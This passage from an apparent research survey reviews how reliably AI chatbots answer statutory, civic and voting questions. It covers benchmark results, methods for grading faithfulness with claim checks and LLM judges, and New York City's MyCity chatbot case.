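Many of the questions have only two possible answers, so guessing would be right about half the time. ChatGPT-5.1 did worse than guessing on the new amendments and never declined to answer, which suggests that it was confidently applying the old rule. Neither of the two models tested on those amendments gave fully correct legal reasoning from memory on any question. Claude Sonnet 3.7 declined to answer 22 of the questions and got 30% of the rest right.

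Web search helped the Claude models a great deal but did not help ChatGPT-5.2. With search, the three models tested on older versions of the statute scored 0.20 to 0.24 points (out of 1) lower on events before late October 2014 than on later ones. Prior and colleagues attribute this to search engines favouring recent pages and so returning the current statute. When the search covered only the versions in force on the relevant date, the OpenAI and Anthropic models' scores rose to between 73% and 87%.

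The figures for answers from memory are flawed because the researchers instructed the models to rely only on the legal texts provided, even when there were none, and to use a set phrase if the information was insufficient. This probably explains some of the refusals. Gemini, another language model, wrote the questions, and legal experts accepted 312 of 697. All five tested models date from 2025. Newer models are trained on more recent law, but parliaments continue to amend statutes after any model's training ends.

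### The rule is local

In Curran and colleagues' comparison of Los Angeles, London and Sydney, models made more errors about the places with less written about them. The same pattern appears between levels of government. *CIVI* (Liu, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models with web search on 4,097 questions about government rules and services in the United States, Canada and Australia. The questions came from 576 official web pages, divided equally among federal, state or provincial, and local governments. Each question had eight options, and a model got credit only if it picked all the correct ones and no others.

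The models answered 65.6% of the federal questions correctly on average, 62.6% of the state or provincial ones and 56.7% of the local ones. Accuracy varied less by country, with averages between 59.1% and 63.4% for the three countries. Five volunteers from the researchers' own circle, using an ordinary search engine with unlimited time, averaged 92.7% on a sample of 150 questions. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 77.3% on the same questions. The volunteers were a small and probably well-educated group, but their score shows that most of the answers were available online.

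The drop varied by model. Claude Haiku 4.5 did 22.5 percentage points worse on local questions than on federal ones, while GPT-5.4 did 1.9 points better. GPT-5.4 searched for 40% of federal questions and 93% of local ones, and Liu and colleagues think the extra searching kept its accuracy from falling. Gemini 3 Flash searched for only 28% of local questions. Searching alone was not enough, though, since Claude Haiku 4.5 searched for nearly every question and had the lowest accuracy of the ten models.

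To find the cause of each wrong answer, the researchers gave each model the official page behind the question and asked again without search. Depending on the model, between 2% and 5% of the wrong answers stayed wrong. For the others, the researchers checked the record of the original search. On average, the model had not searched in 34.5% of the failures, and in another 37.6% it had searched without finding the page. In most of the rest, it had found the page and still answered wrongly.

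The share of failures attributed to searching may be too high, because the model may have found the same information on other pages and failed to use it. All the models used the same search service and could open at most ten pages, so a consumer chatbot with its own search engine might do better or worse. Each question had an answer on a single page, unlike the Thai court cases, where most models answered poorly even when given the right sections. A tenant with a dispute under a city's housing rules could run into both problems, since the model must find the local rule and then apply it.

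Differences between American states cause similar trouble. In *AI for Statutory Simplification* (2025), Hariri and Ho present LaborBench, the source of the unemployment insurance questions that Afane and colleagues used to test Westlaw and LexisNexis. A typical question is whether people in a given state can choose to have state income tax withheld from their benefits, and the answer depends on the state. The codes to search also range in size from about 4,700 sections in Illinois to nearly 160,000 in California.

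Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini and other leading models of the time all had an F1 below 70% on LaborBench. A system that always answered "yes" would have an F1 of 67%, because half of the correct answers are "yes" in the version that Afane and colleagues used, giving a precision of 0.5 and a recall of 1.

Voting rules, such as registration deadlines and ID requirements, also vary by state. Shortly before the 2026 midterm elections, McQue (2026) reported in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* that chatbots were getting facts about voting wrong. States United's *AI and Elections* covers two rounds of questions to ChatGPT and Google's AI search, with 497 responses from six states in autumn 2025 and 402 from three states in early 2026. According to States United, which campaigns for fair elections, the platforms directed voters to the state's official election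 website less than half the time. The other answers may still have been correct, but they did not give voters the best place to check them.

### The question assumes something false

To answer a false-premise question well, a model has to contradict the person asking. Das and colleagues cite a question about how the GDPR requires organisations to submit their assessments and safeguards to a public registry. The GDPR has no such requirement, but many of the systems they tested accepted the premise and built on it.

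The benchmark has only 13 false-premise questions, eight on the GDPR and five on Luxembourg's Civil Code, so one more faulty answer raises a system's rate of faulty answers by 12.5 percentage points on the GDPR or 20 on the Civil Code. On the Civil Code, Mixtral with keyword search had at least one unsupported or contradicted claim in each of its five answers, while GPT-5 with keyword search had none. Across the eight systems, about 45% of the false-premise answers on the Civil Code were faulty, against 23% of the answers to general questions. But on the GDPR, false-premise answers were faulty less often than general ones, at 20% against 29%.

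The 142 questions that an outside legal expert wrote show more clearly which kinds go wrong, because 57 of them have a false premise. The table shows the share of faulty answers for these 57 and for general questions about the law.

| System | GDPR, general | GDPR, false premise | Civil Code, general | Civil Code, false premise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 + Llama 3.1 8B | 34.4% | 53.9% | 30.8% | 41.9% |
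| BM25 + GPT-4 | 21.9% | 23.1% | 11.5% | 9.7% |
| BM25 + GPT-5 | 15.6% | 30.8% | 30.8% | 32.3% |
| E5 + Llama 3.1 8B | 28.1% | 30.8% | 19.2% | 54.8% |
| E5 + GPT-4 | 0.0% | 11.5% | 7.7% | 6.5% |
| E5 + GPT-5 | 15.6% | 23.1% | 15.4% | 38.7% |

Across all answers, 30% of those to false-premise questions were faulty, compared with 19% of those to general questions. The gap was largest for Llama. On Civil Code questions, GPT-4 did about equally well on both types, possibly because its answers were short. They contained about three claims each, compared with about five in GPT-5's, so GPT-5 had more chances to add something unsupported while explaining the user's mistake. The same automatic checker graded all these answers, so its weaknesses apply here too.

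These systems all had passages of the law to work from, so retrieval does not remove the problem, and it may sometimes make it worse. If a tenant asks what to do on day 29 "since the landlord has 28 days", the search could return an old version of section 12, which would seem to confirm the premise.

Das and colleagues also sorted the 317 benchmark questions by who might ask them: a legal expert (156 questions), a civil officer (106) or a citizen (55). They conclude that questions from people without legal training were particularly difficult, but their figures support this only for the Civil Code with keyword search. In that setup, Llama gave faulty answers to 80% of the citizens' questions and 26% of the experts', and Mixtral to 71% and 20%. Both models also received much poorer passages there than the other systems did, and the researchers do not explain why.

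With vector search on the same law, all four models gave fewer faulty answers to citizens' questions than to experts'. On the GDPR, the eight systems gave faulty answers to an average of 14% of citizens' questions and 29% of experts'. This makes sense given what the benchmark's citizens ask. One of their questions is the minimum age at which a child can validly consent to data processing, which a single article answers briefly. GPT-4 wrote these questions, and they are much tidier than what people type when they have a problem.

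### Facts are missing or in everyday words

Nearly every test described so far gives the model a clear question with the relevant facts. In the Thai benchmark, the facts come from judgments, so a court had already decided which facts mattered. Lou and Shin argue that such tests measure an upper bound on how well models would serve people without lawyers, because a legal expert has already picked out the relevant facts and framed the question.

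In a survey by the Federal Judicial Center, the research agency of the US federal courts, chief judges and clerks complained of submissions by people without lawyers that were hard to read, left out material facts or buried them in a long chronological story. About three quarters of the 20 million or so civil cases that state courts receive each year involve at least one party without a lawyer. In New York, 98% of tenants facing eviction in 2013 had no lawyer.

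Research on general tasks suggests how these habits affect language models. In one study that Lou and Shin cite, models silently filled in missing information 41.1% of the time, and their accuracy was up to 20 percentage points lower than with complete prompts. When answering the tenant with the €900 deposit, a model that filled in missing information might assume that the landlord sent no notice of deductions. In another study, additional training in reasoning made models 24% worse on average at recognising when they should not answer, though it improved their scores on reasoning tests. A third found that models use information less well when it is in the middle of a long prompt, where the important fact in a rambling account is likely to be. In a study from 2023, typing and grammar mistakes lowered performance by 20% to 33% across a range of tasks.

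The evidence is indirect, since none of these four studies concerned law and some of the models are now very old. Lou and Shin also ran a small legal experiment. They rewrote multiple-choice questions from LEXam, a set of law school exams, in two ways that imitate the problems in submissions from people without lawyers. All three models they tested did worse on the rewritten versions. Unlike a real conversation, a multiple-choice exam lists the possible answers, but it also prevents the model from asking for missing information.

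Everyday wording also makes the search harder. In the tests on the German Civil Code, which used questions in ordinary language, even the best method missed more than half of the governing sections. The tests did not include lawyers' versions of the same questions, so it is unclear how many of these misses were due to the wording.

People without legal training also bring their own theories of the law, such as the belief that a landlord who misses the deadline loses the right to any deduction. Lou and Shin think the worst outcome, and probably the most common, is that the model bases its answer on the mistaken theory. The person is then less likely to notice the error, because the answer confirms what they already thought.

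In *Assessing the Reliability of Large Language Models in the Bengali Legal Context*, Aftahee, Farhad and colleagues (2025) collected 250 real questions from "Know Your Rights", a Facebook group with more than 200,000 members where verified lawyers answer questions from the Bangladeshi public. Bangladesh has about 40,000 registered lawyers for more than 165 million people. Its law combines statutes, inherited British common law, Islamic law on family matters and the customary law of indigenous communities, so someone asking about an inheritance may not know which applies.

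The researchers put the questions to GPT-4.1 Mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Llama 3 70B and DeepSeek R1. Three Bangladeshi lawyers, each with at least five years in practice, rated the answers for accuracy, completeness and whether they were safe to rely on. The models often wrote well-structured, high-quality answers, but some answers contained invented court cases, incorrect procedures or harmful advice. The lawyers rated GPT-4.1 Mini significantly higher than the others, whereas a language model that graded the same answers found no difference between the four.

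The study confirms that models make serious errors on questions people really asked. It cannot show that the way people ask causes the errors, because Aftahee and colleagues did not test rewritten versions, and the models may instead be weak on Bangladeshi law. All four models are also well behind current ones. A better experiment would give a model each real question twice, once as the person wrote it and once as a lawyer would write it after interviewing that person.

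### The question is in another language

The two studies that directly compare languages disagree. One, *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (De la Fuente, Read and Benzoni, 2026), comes from the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), which studies extremism and disinformation. It examined answers about American elections in ten states, including Arizona, Texas and Georgia, in the run-up to the 2026 midterms. For each state, the researchers wrote 15 ordinary questions about when, where and how to vote, and five about past controversies or disputed claims. They put the questions in English and Spanish to the default consumer models of six companies: GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.5 Flash, Grok 4.3, Muse Spark and DeepSeek V4 Pro. This gave 400 responses per model and 2,400 in total.

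ISD (2026) reported that the chatbots often gave outdated, unclear or inaccurate answers and did notably worse in Spanish. Max Read, one of the researchers, said the chatbots also volunteer information people didn't ask for and present it too confidently. Similarly, in the British test of questions about government services, the models' answers contained many more claims than the reference answers.

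Alrajeh's test of the GDPR and the Saudi privacy law found no consistent effect of language, but most of its questions were about which article covers a subject, and an article number is the same in any language. A voter's question needs an explanation in sentences, where the model can more easily leave out a condition or use the wrong term. The language of the law may also matter. Saudi Arabia writes its laws in Arabic, so Arabic speakers there ask in the law's own language, while a Spanish-speaking voter in Texas asks about rules written in English. Neither study tested these explanations.

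Sample size also matters. Alrajeh had only 372 responses, divided among three models, two laws and two languages, so a moderate effect could have gone unnoticed. ISD had more than six times as many, but all of them concerned voting, where rules differ from state to state and change between elections.

Other studies do not settle the question. Das and colleagues tested the GDPR in English and Luxembourg's Civil Code in French, so a difference in their results could come from the law or from the language. Liu and colleagues used only English pages and questions, even for Canada, where federal services are also available in French. They found that models do worse on local rules, but their study does not show how models would do for a French speaker in Montreal, who may face difficulties with both local rules and language.

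## How can faithfulness be measured?

The most precise way to measure faithfulness is to split an answer into claims and check each one against the law, but the result depends heavily on which text is used for the check. Das and colleagues tested GPT-5 with keyword search on Luxembourg's Civil Code and found that 1.2% of its claims had no support in either the reference answer or the retrieved passages. When they checked against the reference answer alone, 33.6% had no support.

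### Splitting an answer into claims

Suppose a chatbot tells the tenant with the €900 deposit: "The landlord had 14 days to return your deposit, counted from the day you returned the keys. The landlord may deduct money only for damage. You can also claim interest for the delay." A grader would split this answer into four claims and compare each with the Tenancy Act.

| Claim | Label | Reason |
|---|---|---|
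| The landlord had 14 days | Supported | Section 12(1) |
| The 14 days began when the tenant returned the keys | Supported | Section 2 defines the end of the tenancy this way |
| The landlord may deduct money only for damage | Contradicted | Section 12(2) also allows deductions for unpaid rent |
| The tenant can claim interest | Unsupported | The Act does not mention interest |

The ordinary rates count both unsupported and contradicted claims as faulty, while the strict rates count only contradicted ones. If answer i has nᵢ claims, of which uᵢ are unsupported and cᵢ contradicted, then

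claim-level rate = Σ(uᵢ + cᵢ) / Σnᵢ

strict claim-level rate = Σcᵢ / Σnᵢ

answer-level rate = number of answers with uᵢ + cᵢ ≥ 1 / number of answers

strict answer-level rate = number of answers with cᵢ ≥ 1 / number of answers

The answer above has a claim-level rate of 50% and a strict rate of 25%. Some of the strict rates for the eight systems on two European laws are higher than the ordinary ones, possibly because a claim can contradict the reference answer and still match a retrieved passage. The ordinary rate would accept such a claim, while the strict rate might count it.

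Checking claims by hand is slow, so Das and colleagues used RefChecker, a program in which GPT-4 extracts the claims and labels them. They report that about 98% of the extracted claims were valid, although their own totals (838 valid claims out of 968) give 87%. The labels were less accurate. On the GDPR, the program gave the same label as a legal expert to 73% of the claims the expert had labelled as supported and 72% of the unsupported ones. On the Civil Code, the figures were 82% and 62%.

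GPT-5's results on the Civil Code show why the comparison text matters. About 66% of its claims matched the reference answer, and another 32% matched only a retrieved passage. Claims in the second group can be true additions to the reference answer or real rules that do not apply to the question, and both count as sound in the 1.2% rate. Some researchers call the share of claims supported by the retrieved passages "faithfulness", but it measures only how well an answer is grounded in those passages.

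None of these rates penalises omissions. To measure those, a grader also has to split the reference answer into claims and calculate recall, the share of those claims that the chatbot's answer contains. GPT-5's recall on the Civil Code was 84%, so its answers left out about a sixth of the expected content while making almost no unsupported claims. Das and colleagues consider omissions less serious than false statements because users can find the missing details by searching. That may be true for a lawyer, but a tenant who has never heard of the exception in section 12(2) has no reason to search for it.

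Evaluators can score citations with precision, recall and F1, as in the Thai test. Sections 2, 12(1) and 12(2) govern the tenant's question. An answer that cites only section 12(1) has a precision of 1, a recall of 1/3 and an F1 of 0.5. An answer that cites all three and section 9 has a precision of 3/4, a recall of 1 and an F1 of 0.86.

### From claims to answers

If each claim had the same probability p of being faulty, independently of the others, an answer with M claims would contain at least one faulty claim with probability

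1 − (1 − p)^M

GPT-5's Civil Code answers had 7.5 claims on average, and the average claim-level fault rate was 1.2%. If faults occurred independently, 8.7% of answers would have at least one, and Das and colleagues observed 8.3%. For Llama 3.1 8B, with 6.1 claims per answer and a fault rate of 17.9%, the same calculation gives 70%, but the observed figure was 45.8%. Llama's faults therefore cluster in the same answers.

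The counts per answer confirm this. Of Llama's 168 answers, 91 had no faulty claims, and the other 77 had 154 in total, an average of two each. The match for GPT-5 is partly a coincidence, since its 14 faulty answers contained 20 faulty claims. Pooling all its claims gives a fault rate of 1.6%, from which the formula predicts that 11% of answers would be faulty. The published 1.2% is lower because it averages the rates of individual answers, so a long answer with several faults counts no more than a short one with none. Pooling lowers the prediction for Llama to 63%, which is still far above the actual 45.8%.

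It makes sense for errors to cluster in the same answers if the search is often at fault, because an answer written without the governing provision is likely to be wrong in several places. Llama did receive poor passages. An evaluation should report both rates, since neither can replace the other. The answer-level rate comes closer to measuring how many citizens receive a wrong statement, while developers can use the claim-level rate to see how much of the text is wrong.

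### What a citation check misses

A program can check whether cited sections exist in the law without any legal judgement, and at almost no cost even for thousands of answers. To check whether a cited section governs the question, a lawyer has to list the governing sections once for each question. To check whether the law supports the answer, someone has to read every new answer. The table shows which of these checks would catch the faulty answers about the deposit.

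| Faulty answer | Does the section exist? | Does the section govern the question? | Does the text in force support the answer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21 days, under section 12(1) | Passes | Passes | Caught |
| The landlord owes €900, under section 12(1) | Passes | Passes | Caught if the grader also reads section 12(2) |
| Three times the deposit, under section 47 | Caught | Caught | Caught |
| 14 days, under section 9 | Passes | Caught | Caught only by comparison with section 9 itself |
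| 28 days, under section 12(1) | Passes | Passes | Caught if the grader has the current wording |

Existing tests seldom check which wording of the law an answer relies on. Akarajaradwong and colleagues examined 53 legal benchmarks from 19 jurisdictions and found that 44 cite statutes in at least some of their reference answers. Only nine clearly record which version of the law an answer relies on, and none grades models on using the right version.

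Reference answers also go out of date. About 2.3% of the citations in an earlier Thai benchmark by the same group no longer matched the law after two years. One was to the Civil and Commercial Code's section on the minimum age for marriage, which the 2025 marriage equality act amended. A model that gave the new age would have lost points for a correct answer.

### Does the source entitle the writer to the claim?

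Taranukhin and Shwartz propose a broader test. They argue that researchers should treat legal hallucination as a failure of warrant, meaning that the cited authority does not entitle the writer to make the claim. They define warrant as a relation between a claim, an authority and a context, which includes the place, date, court and stage of the proceedings. The authority must exist, support the claim, apply in that context, be current on the relevant date, and have the legal status that the answer gives it. A government leaflet fails the last condition if an answer presents it as binding law.

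They apply the test only to consequential claims, those that might lead a reasonable user to act differently. A deadline is consequential, but a remark that deadlines vary usually is not. A grader then gives each claim one of seven labels:

- Direct support: the source says so, and the person's situation meets its conditions.
- Inferential support: the claim follows from the source through a definition, an exception or a cross-reference.
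- Partial support: the source supports only a narrower claim. Section 12(1) supports "landlords have 14 days" but not "your landlord owes you €900".
- Contradiction: the source refutes the claim.
- No address: the source covers the topic but does not settle the point.
- Out of scope: the source does not apply because of its place, date or status.
- Unsettled: valid sources conflict, or none decides the question.

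Partial support is the most useful addition to the three usual labels because it covers answers that overlook an exception. With only those three, a grader would have to call the €900 claim supported or unsupported, and neither label would show what went wrong.

The grader also judges whether the response was appropriate. Depending on the question, a system should answer, narrow its answer, ask for a fact, warn, decline, correct a false premise, or do several of these at once. An answer that presents an unsupported deadline as settled law in a high-risk situation gets no credit for appropriateness, however helpful the rest is.

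Finally, Taranukhin and Shwartz weight each consequential claim by the harm an error could do:

weighted error = Σ w(c) over the faulty claims / Σ w(c) over all claims

Suppose an answer has three correct minor claims, each with a weight of 1, and a wrong deadline with a weight of 5. Its unweighted claim-level error rate is 25%, but its weighted error rate is 5/8, or 63%. The weights are a matter of judgement, so the researchers want evaluators to fix them before the test and report how the results change under other weights.

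They tried out the labels on six questions, with three answers to each. One question was how many days a tenant has to file a claim when the landlord will not repair the heating, with no mention of where the tenant lived. The first answer gave 30 days, the second was a refusal to help, and the third explained the usual steps and asked for the location and the date on which the tenant had notified the landlord. Only the third passed. Across all six questions, every answer cited or referred to a real and relevant source, but only seven of the 18 responded appropriately.

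The researchers wrote all 18 answers themselves and designed the questions to separate these measures. The trial therefore shows that graders can apply the labels, but not how often chatbots fail. Taranukhin and Shwartz say their case would be weaker if the fuller records rarely changed how systems compare. The results for Los Angeles, London and Sydney support one part of their case, since almost none of the faulty responses there cited a non-existent law. However, an ordinary check of each claim against the right text would also have found most of those errors. For questions about statutes, the main additions to that check are the test of whether a provision applies to the person asking and the credit for asking about missing facts.

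### Can language models spot unsupported claims?

In *When Citations Mislead?*, Demir and Canbaz (2026) tested whether models can do this checking. They built their test from 85 decisions of New York's highest court and from parentheticals, the short notes in which lawyers explain what a cited decision establishes. A language model wrote 849 notes that the decisions support, then altered them to produce notes that the decisions refute or do not address. Of the resulting 3,396 claims, half were refuted, a quarter were supported and a quarter were not addressed. Seven models had to label each claim after receiving the full text of the decision.

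| Model | Accuracy | Refuted claims accepted as supported | Unaddressed claims accepted as supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 97% | 3.4% | 3.7% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 95% | 2.4% | 8.3% |
| GLM 4.7 | 94% | 1.2% | 9.6% |
| Qwen3 235B | 93% | 3.0% | 12.6% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 90% | 6.7% | 13.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 90% | 9.1% | 11.7% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 81% | 4.4% | 48.8% |

Every model was worse at detecting missing support than at detecting contradictions. On average, the models correctly labelled 96% of claims that reversed the outcome of a case, but 72% of claims that added a plausible precedent the court had never mentioned. Llama 3.3 70B correctly labelled 24% of the claims with an added precedent.

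Some of the failures are debatable. One claim described a conviction as "leaving the scene of a personal injury accident", but the decision gave only the number of the section that defines the offence. Most models accepted the claim. The description was legally accurate, so it would not have misled a reader, but it fails a strict test of grounding.

The test has other limitations. Demir and Canbaz used Gemini 3 Flash to collect the examples that guided the writing of the claims, which may have helped that model come first. The models in the test are older than today's leading ones. The claims concern court decisions, but a checker of statutes would also have to follow definitions and exceptions across sections.

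### How far LLM judges agree

Most of the scores in this field come from LLM judges, and changing the judge can change the score. Dalerci and colleagues tested this for their German benchmark. They had GPT-4o Mini grade the same 200 samples for each task ten times. Its average scores were stable, with 95% confidence intervals 0.009 to 0.021 wide on a scale from 0 to 1. They then had GPT-4o Mini, Llama 3.3 70B and Mistral Large 3 grade the same 200 samples for each measure.

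The three judges often disagreed. The researchers measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. By convention, 0.67 is the lowest acceptable value. Alpha was 0.68 when the judges checked the facts in answers to questions and 0.51 when they checked whether a text supported an answer. For the other measures, it was between 0.42 and 0.55. Scores varied two to four times as much between judges as between repeated runs of one judge, so rerunning one judge does little to reveal how much judges disagree.

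The judges differed systematically. GPT-4o Mini gave the lowest score for support on 90% of the samples. It rejected some answers that exactly matched the reference, on the grounds that the source did not state a causal link outright. Llama 3.3 70B accepted reasonable inferences, which fits its tendency in the New York test to accept claims that a decision does not address. It was also the judge in the comparison of Portugal's government chatbot with a local system, so it may have missed some unsupported statements there.

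Dalerci and colleagues found no significant sign that judges favour their own model's answers. Each judge graded only 40 of its own answers for each measure, so a small bias could have gone unnoticed.

Human graders disagree too. For *Legal Research Bench* (2026), three attorneys and three LLM judges marked 341 items drawn from 45 answers. Individual attorneys agreed with the majority of the attorneys on 83.4% of the items. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance, was 0.64 for the attorneys and between 0.71 and 0.73 for the LLM judges. It is calculated as

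kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

*Beyond Case Law* (2026) tests models with questions about statutes. A judge and human raters agreed on 88.3% of GPT-4o's answers. The judge marked 62.1% as correct and the humans 72%, so chance would produce agreement on 0.621 × 0.72 + 0.379 × 0.28, or 55.3%. Kappa is therefore (0.883 − 0.553) / (1 − 0.553), or 0.74.

High agreement among LLM judges does not show that they are right. *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026) compared three Thai bar examiners with 26 LLM judges on 15 exam answers. For ten of the answers, the grading rules were clear and everyone gave similar marks. On the other five, one examiner read the rules differently from the other two, and 22 of the 26 LLM judges gave marks in or near the range of those two examiners' marks. A panel of three LLM judges agreed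 with each other much more (alpha 0.77) than the examiners did (0.36), but only because the models adopted the majority reading. Where lawyers disagree about a provision, a panel of LLM judges could make the law look settled.

A judge can also be reliable on one kind of text and unreliable on another. *BenGER* (2026) tested whether LLM judges could replace a human reviewer of answers to German legal problems. The pass mark was 0.5. When the reference was the expert who had created the problem, GPT-5.4 Mini scored 0.60 as a judge of answers written by people and 0.00 as a judge of answers written by models. An organisation grading a chatbot should therefore test its judge on answers from that chatbot.

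### Correcting for a judge's mistakes

An evaluator who knows how often a judge errs can correct the overall rate. Sensitivity is the share of faulty answers that the judge flags, and specificity is the share of sound answers that it accepts. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) recommend a formula from 1978 in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*. Written for error rates, it is

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

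Suppose a judge flags 10% of a chatbot's answers and has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 95%. The true rate of faulty answers is then (0.10 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.95 − 1), or about 6.7%. Among 1,000 answers, 67 would be faulty and the judge would flag 53 of them. It would also flag 5% of the 933 sound answers, which is 47, so nearly half of its flags would be wrong.

The correction can be large. The judge in *Beyond Case Law* marked 37.9% of the answers incorrect, whereas the human raters marked 28% incorrect. The judge caught 97% of the answers the humans rejected but accepted only 85% of those they approved, often because it marked down correct answers for being too vague. With these rates, the formula corrects the judge's figure to 28%, the same as the human raters'.

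To estimate sensitivity and specificity, people have to label some of the answers by hand, which adds uncertainty. If the observed rate is p, the corrected rate r and the number of judged answers n, and people have labelled s sound and f faulty answers, the standard error is approximately

√[p(1 − p)/n + (1 − r)² × spec(1 − spec)/s + r² × sens(1 − sens)/f] / (sens + spec − 1)

With 1,000 judged answers and 100 hand-labelled answers of each kind, the example has a standard error of 3 percentage points, so the true rate could be from about 1% to 13%. Labelling 500 sound answers instead of 100 narrows the range to about 3% to 10%. Judging more answers without labelling any more would help much less. When errors are rare, most of the uncertainty comes from the judge's false alarms, so most labelling time should go to sound answers. Lee and colleagues suggest labelling about ten answers of each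 kind first and using the results to decide how to divide the rest.

The formula fails when the judge is barely better than chance, because its denominator is then close to zero. RefChecker detected contradictions among the GDPR claims with a sensitivity of 14% and a specificity of 92%, which makes the denominator 0.06. Dividing by 0.06 multiplies any error in the observed rate by about 17, so no correction can make the strict rates for the GDPR reliable.

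*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns against applying the same correction for judge error to different models. Suppose two chatbots each give faulty answers 10% of the time, and the judge catches 80% of one's errors but only 60% of the other's, perhaps because the second writes more fluently. If an evaluator assumes 80% for both, the corrected rates are 10% and 7.3%, and the second chatbot wrongly looks better because the judge misses more of its errors. To prevent this, the evaluator needs hand-labelled answers from each model.

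### How many answers to check

A system that makes no errors in a test may still make some in use. If the true error rate is r, the chance of seeing no errors in n independent answers is (1 − r)^n. Setting this chance to 5% gives a 95% confidence upper limit on r of roughly 3/n. A chatbot that makes no errors in 300 answers could still be wrong 1% of the time, or on 100 of the housing office's 10,000 questions a year.

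GPT-5 with keyword search made no errors on the five false-premise questions about Luxembourg's Civil Code, but with five answers the upper 95% confidence limit on its error rate is 45%. When a legal expert wrote 31 new false-premise questions, ten of GPT-5's answers were faulty.

To estimate a rate r to within a margin of d with 95% confidence, an evaluator needs about

n = 1.96² × r(1 − r) / d²

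answers. For a rate of 5% and a margin of one percentage point, that is 3.84 × 0.0475 / 0.0001, or about 1,800. Telling two systems apart takes even more. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between error rates of 5% and 7%, an evaluator would need about 2,200 answers from each. These numbers refer to answers, because claims from the same answer tend to be wrong together, and 1,800 claims from 240 answers contain less information than 1,800 separate answers.

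Differences between neighbouring models in a ranking are often meaningless. When Dalerci and colleagues calculated confidence intervals for their question-answering scores, they could not separate the top model from 15 others. Only two of the 38 pairs of neighbouring models had clearly different scores.

### What a test set for a civic service needs

A public body that wants to know how often its chatbot misleads people should start by testing it on a random sample of the questions people send, with personal details removed but the wording otherwise unchanged. Questions written by a language model are tidier than real ones, and error rates on deliberately difficult questions do not describe ordinary use. The evaluator still needs a separate set of difficult questions to find weaknesses, because a random sample may contain too few of them. The two results should be reported separately.

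The table gives examples for the Tenancy Act, based mainly on the kinds of test that Taranukhin and Shwartz recommend.

| What the question tests | Example | A faithful response |
|---|---|---|
| A past event | "I gave back the keys on 1 December 2024. When was my deposit due?" | Applies the old 28 days and says 29 December |
| An omitted fact | "My landlord has kept my deposit for three weeks. Do I get it all back?" | Asks about a written notice of deductions |
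| A false premise | "Which section lets me claim three times the deposit?" | Says that the Act has no such rule |
| A question the text does not settle | "Does the landlord owe me interest?" | Says that the Act does not mention interest and another law might |
| A similar but different rule | "How much notice do I get before an inspection?" | Says 14 days, under section 9 |

Pairs of questions that differ in one fact are especially useful. The tenant could ask about the €900 twice, once mentioning the letter of 10 March and once leaving it out. A chatbot that gives the same answer both times has ignored the exception, even if one of the answers is correct.

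For each question, the evaluator should record the place, the relevant date, the governing provisions as worded on that date, and the conditions that a complete answer must mention. When parliament amends a provision, the evaluator can keep the old question in the set as a test of earlier law and add a new one to cover the change. The public body should also keep part of the set secret, as the Thai researchers did.

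Each possible error needs a severity grade before testing begins. Taranukhin and Shwartz use three grades and put errors involving deadlines, eligibility, loss of housing, detention or irreversible steps in the highest. A wrong subsection number beside a correct explanation would usually belong in the lowest. An evaluator can then report high-severity errors separately, because an average would hide them among harmless ones.

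Lawyers who know the local law should grade the answers, and at least two of them should grade the same sample so that the evaluator can measure how often they agree. If they disagree because the law is unsettled, the evaluator should record that and give credit to answers that mention it.

Taranukhin and Shwartz estimate that 250 questions with three answers each would take 125 to 250 hours of expert work, or 10 to 20 minutes per answer. At that pace, the 1,800 answers needed to estimate a 5% error rate to within one percentage point would take 300 to 600 hours. A public body could have an LLM judge mark all 1,800 and ask lawyers to label several hundred of them, mostly sound ones, to correct the judge's estimate of the error rate. Lawyers should also review every answer to a high-severity question, because this correction adjusts only the overall rate and doesn't show which answers the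 judge got wrong.

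## What has happened when public bodies and citizens relied on such answers?

New York City took its business chatbot offline in early 2026, almost two years after reporters found it giving employers unlawful advice. The British and Canadian governments still run their chatbots and report that about nine in ten answers are accurate. The United States launched a much broader chatbot in September 2026, and within a day some users could no longer get answers to political questions. These cases show which kinds of error reach the public, but nobody has counted how many people acted on a wrong answer.

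### New York City's business chatbot

In October 2023 New York City Mayor Eric Adams announced a chatbot for business owners as part of MyCity, an overhaul of the city's online services. It ran on Microsoft's AI service and was meant to draw on more than 2,000 of the city's web pages for businesses. On 29 March 2024 The Markup, a technology investigations newsroom, and THE CITY, a local newsroom, published the results of testing it with ordinary employers' and landlords' questions. Four days later, The Markup published *Malfunctioning NYC AI Chatbot Still Active Despite Widespread Evidence* (2024).

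| Question | Chatbot's answer | The rule |
|---|---|---|
| May a business take a cut of its workers' tips? | Yes | No |
| May a shop refuse cash? | Yes | No, under a city law of 2020 |
| Must landlords accept tenants on rental assistance? | No | Yes, with some exceptions |

Quartz found the third rule on the city's own website, on a page explaining that this kind of discrimination has been illegal since 2008. The reporters could see only the chatbot's answers, so they couldn't tell whether its search had missed such pages or the model had misread them.

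The city left the chatbot running. Adams promised to fix the problems, and an adviser compared the chatbot to early MapQuest, an online map service that also improved with time. The city added a warning not to treat the responses as legal or professional advice, but when a reporter then asked whether the chatbot was suitable for professional business advice, it answered yes. A tenants' lawyer asked whether New Yorkers may withhold rent if the landlord doesn't make repairs and got a flat no, but The Markup got two very different replies when it asked the same question twice in the same words.

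The city later improved some of the chatbot's answers and apparently restricted the questions it would accept. The chatbot stayed online until a new mayor, Zohran Mamdani, looked for savings. According to The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026), a member of Mamdani's transition team had seen the reporting and suggested the chatbot as a possible cut. Mamdani called it "functionally unusable" and put its cost at around half a million dollars. It was offline by 4 February 2026.

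The reporters were looking for errors, so their findings don't show how often the chatbot was wrong. But they found errors on basic matters. For example, the chatbot failed to give the correct minimum wage, which nearly every employer in the city needs to know.

### GOV.UK Chat

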